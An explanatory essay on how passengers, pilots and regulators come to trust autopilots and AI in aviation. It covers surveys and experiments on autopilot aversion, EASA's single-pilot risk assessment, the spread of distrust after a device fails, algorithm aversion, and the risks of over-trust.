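Passengers may not realise how much of flying is already automated. Undark's *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots* (2019) cites surveys in which many consumers thought pilots flew by hand far more than they do. Passengers' comfort on today's flights may therefore have little to do with trust in the autopilot.

In *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir tested this in four online studies. They first asked 885 people how safe they would feel in 12 situations during a flight. Some read that a human pilot was flying, some that the autopilot was, and some nothing about who was flying. Aversion to the autopilot was strongest for landings at night and in poor visibility. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 2,431 more people, who imagined landing at night in fog and again felt less safe with the autopilot.

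Automatic landing has proven safety advantages at night and in fog, and crews normally have to use it when visibility is very low. A passenger who would prefer the pilot to land by hand in thick fog would therefore prefer the more dangerous option. Anxiety, education and experience of air travel made no difference to the effect.

In the last study, which had another 1,208 participants, Wynns and Amir told some people that the pilot and the autopilot worked as a team. These people felt safer than those who read only about the autopilot. According to the researchers' analysis, this was because the description made them worry less that the pilot would sit back and stop paying attention.

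This suggests that passengers mainly trust the pilot. They were answering about an imagined flight, and how safe they say they feel may not affect which ticket they buy. But in an American poll, AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), the public similarly had the most confidence in pilots to keep flying safe and the least in federal agencies. The interviews took place shortly after the January collision near Washington, yet 55 percent still had at least moderate confidence in the agencies, down from 62 percent a year earlier.

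### What the second pilot does

Proposals to fly with fewer pilots raise the question of whether passengers are right to put so much weight on the crew. UBS argued that pilotless aircraft would be safer because human error causes 70 to 80 percent of accidents. That figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. Suppose that for every 10 accidents that happen, pilots cause 8 and prevent another 20. A machine that made none of the pilots' mistakes but prevented only half of those 20 would eliminate 8 accidents and allow 10 new ones, raising the total from 10 to 12.

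Aircraft makers have proposed having only one pilot at the controls for part of a flight, a more modest change than a pilotless airliner. DW's *Would you fly with one pilot in the cockpit?* (2025) describes Airbus's plan to do this during the cruise phase of long flights, with more automation to help, while the other pilot sleeps. European rules currently require two pilots on every jet airliner.

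Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the plan in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA that used interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the simulated version, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and get briefed. They found three main problems.

A pilot flying alone has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, a pilot picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. A computer could check some predictable tasks, but not all of them.

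If a pilot flying alone falls ill, an automated system has to detect it. In an earlier simulation study, a fellow pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as good at this, particularly when the pilot is only partly impaired. Software could check for illogical commands instead, but a sick pilot may give no commands, and in cruise a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time either.

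The sleeping pilot also can't help at once, because people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

Using the toilet is also a problem, because a lone pilot can't leave the seat and healthy pilots go about every two hours on average.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in current cockpits was as safe as flying with two, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). This does not show that it would be dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not judge some planned systems because manufacturers had not given them the details. Pilots already fly alone for short periods, including while a colleague naps for up to 45 minutes.

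EASA now wants proof that any new cockpit technology helps in normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot. Passengers therefore have good reason to value the pilots, though they underrate the autopilot in fog.

### When one device fails

Passengers judge an aircraft with very little information, so a visible fault could affect their trust in everything on board. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. Some were asked to imagine that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot announced that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. Everyone then rated the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

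People who had read about the masks trusted the devices less overall, and the difference was statistically significant. In most cases, trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. The experiment was too small to show whether trust in the masks really fell more.

Winter and colleagues call the reaction illogical to some extent, because the devices are independent. That seems a little harsh on passengers. Suppose that one aircraft in 100 is badly maintained, and that the masks drop by mistake once in 1,000 flights on those aircraft and once in 100,000 on the rest. After a false release, the probability that the aircraft is badly maintained is

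$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{-3}}{0.01 \times 10^{-3} + 0.99 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 0.5$$

The figure was 1 percent before the masks fell. A passenger who now worries about the landing gear is reasoning quite well, though these numbers are invented and the real ones may be less alarming.

Distrust of one automated aid can spread to others. In earlier experiments that Winter and colleagues summarise, students watched several gauges, each with its own automated aid. One unreliable aid lowered their trust in the reliable ones, even after the experimenters had told them accurately how reliable each aid was. False alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did. In Muir and Moray's simulated plant, however, distrust did not spread to separate components. Their participants controlled the plant themselves and may have learned to tell its parts apart.

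None of these experiments tested whether the failure of one AI system reduces trust in an unrelated system that is also called AI. It plausibly could, since some people suspected SMART when flights stopped across the United States in November 2026, before anyone had evidence against it.

People may also react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely to choose the model, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Seeing a person make larger errors reduced their confidence in that person much less.

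In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people advice on numerical estimates, such as the weight of a stranger in a photograph. People followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

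The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes and Dietvorst's had. People may start with a fairly generous opinion of a machine, then trust it much less after the first mistake they see.

In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the experimenters allowed only a small change. Similarly, passengers felt safer when a pilot was working with the autopilot. In both cases, people accepted the machine more readily when a person was involved, whether or not that involvement improved the result.

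### What pilots think of AI

Pilots know the automation better than passengers do, so their trust might carry over more easily. Miller and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots between November 2024 and August 2025, three-quarters of them airline captains or first officers. In this table, "yes" combines the two most positive answers and "no" the two most negative. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

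| Question to pilots | Yes (%) | Neutral (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust AI to assist with pilot tasks? | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Are you confident that AI is safe and reliable? | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Would you trust it to prevent a mistake without your intervention? | 25 | 39 | 36 |
| Would you trust its decision as much as a human's? | 17 | 36 | 47 |
| Is it important to understand how it makes decisions? | 79 | 15 | 6 |
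| Is it important to be able to override it and stay involved? | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The text of the paper gives a more favorable picture, reporting that 71 percent of pilots believed in the safety and reliability of AI, but that figure counts neutral answers as positive. The researchers had also told pilots that terrain warning systems were a simple form of AI, so a pilot who answered with those familiar warnings in mind may view a neural network differently. Only 61 percent saw a clear distinction between automation and AI.

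Trust fell as the questions moved from assistance to independent action. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) found a similar pattern among 125 current, former and trainee pilots. Four-fifths rejected flying with fewer pilots. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for one pilot during cruise and 1.59 for one pilot for the whole flight.

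Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept smaller crews, but the correlation was only 0.32. Differences in trust therefore account for about a tenth (0.32²) of the variation in acceptance. Many pilots evidently trust automation as a helper but don't want it to replace a colleague.

Pilots who felt less secure in their jobs were not significantly more opposed, which suggests that the opposition was not simply an attempt to protect those jobs. The measure of job insecurity was fairly crude, though, and 125 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, the pilots' own comments were mainly about emergencies, workload and losing someone to check their decisions, which are similar to the problems that Rutten and colleagues identified.

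The evidence on other operators is less direct. Neither the study of British air traffic controllers nor the study of Nordic grid operators measured whether trust in conventional tools would extend to tools that use machine learning.

### Will acceptance follow a good record?

UBS expected the problem to be solved with time, writing that the greater willingness of younger people "bodes well for the technology as the population ages", as Mogg reports. Some historical evidence supports this. The autopilot became routine within a decade of its first use in an airliner, and pilots who had flown in two-person crews had fewer doubts about such crews. If people mostly fear machines they haven't tried, opposition to AI should fade as its record grows.

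Age may affect acceptance as UBS hoped. In the survey by Kranich and colleagues, older pilots were somewhat less accepting, although pilots with more flying experience were not. In Spain, younger travellers and those who travelled more often had more confidence in AI's potential. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether young people will keep their views as they grow older.

Exposure has built less trust among passengers. After more than 90 years of autopilots, people in Wynns and Amir's studies, including regular travellers, still felt less safe with one landing their aircraft in fog. Passengers can't see into the cockpit and may credit the pilots with a good landing that the computer made, so they can rely on a machine all their lives without learning how well it performs.

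So acceptance, in the sense of people continuing to buy tickets, may well follow a period of uneventful use. This prediction is plausible, but it gives nobody a reason to think the machine is safe. People get used to dangerous machines too. The 737 MAX had about four fatal crashes per million flights before regulators grounded it. At that rate, the chance of no crash in the first 200,000 flights would have been

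$$e^{-4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.45$$

An aircraft twenty times as dangerous as the average therefore had almost an even chance of completing 200,000 flights with a clean record. Passengers who grew comfortable with it during that time would have been wrong about its safety, even though they were responding to real experience.

EASA's plan for new cockpit technology makes better use of the time pilots spend with it. Two pilots fly with the technology first, so EASA can collect data on what it does while someone can still correct it. The pilots may also come to trust the technology, but the plan's purpose is to collect evidence.

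### Does the old record count for new machines?

ALPA, the American pilots' union, comes closest to arguing that automation's record does not carry over to AI. According to *The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and Halawi, 2023), the union holds that a machine replacing the second pilot would have to sense, assess, react, adapt and interact as a person does, and no current cockpit system does all of this.

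The union's argument can be extended. Airliners achieved their safety record with automation and two pilots together, so removing a pilot changes the system that produced the record. If an airline also replaces written rules with a learned system, it loses much of what made the record useful for predicting future safety: behaviour that stays fixed, a specification that engineers can check, and changes small enough to examine one at a time.

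Frequent updates show why this matters. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each accumulates 750,000 hours in three months. If the supplier retrains the software every three months, even a perfect record for one version supports a bound of only

$$\frac{3}{750{,}000} = \frac{1}{250{,}000}$$

failures per hour before the next version arrives. Engineers can often show that a small change to conventional software leaves the rest of the program alone, but they may have no way to show this for a retrained network.

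The objection is too broad if it covers everything people call AI. The ACAS Xu networks never change in use, and engineers proved some of their properties. A simple monitor can also justify some trust in the learned controller it checks, as long as the two don't fail together. Part of the reasoning for trusting older automation carries over to such systems, and least to an AI agent that its supplier updates at will.

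Aviation's safety record is due partly to institutions. Investigators publish what went wrong, and regulators can ground a fleet overnight. These arrangements could work for AI too, if investigators can find out why a learned system failed and someone can check that the repair worked. They are probably the best reason for a passenger to trust a new kind of machine. Yet Americans have less confidence in federal agencies than in pilots to keep flying safe, so the public may give little weight to the part of the system that transfers best to AI.

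### Is too much trust the greater danger?

Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automation, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a machine seems, the less attention its operator pays to it and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. Miller and colleagues apply this to cockpits. On this view, companies trying to win pilots' trust in AI could make pilots less attentive to it and less able to step in when it fails.

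Most people say in surveys that they trust AI very little, but the surveys mainly covered systems they had not used, whereas Endsley is concerned with people who have watched a machine work well for months. Stated distrust doesn't protect people much either. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still, on average, followed most of its false instructions. It is sensible that 93 percent of pilots want to be able to override AI, but this doesn't show that they would notice when to do so.

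Algorithm aversion offers some protection, because people rely on a machine less after they see it make a mistake, but this works only when the mistake is visible. Users will have little reason to suspect an AI tool that recommends a slightly worse route every day. They may also abandon a tool that performs better than they do because it gave one absurd answer.

Too little trust can also do harm. If airlines had pilots fly by hand in fog, as passengers prefer, more flights would probably crash. Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins, who study automation in aircraft and cars, do not recommend general suspicion. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* quotes them crediting the airlines' low accident rate to an effort to teach crews the strengths and limits of both people and machines. Training can't be the whole explanation, but their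 account fits the British controllers, who use a flawed tool well because they know its flaws.

The danger of excess trust depends on who has it. A passenger who trusts the aircraft too much doesn't affect the flight once the doors have closed, but a pilot who trusts it too much may remove the last check on the machine. A regulator who makes the same mistake can remove a check from every aircraft of that type, as the FAA did when it accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within seconds.
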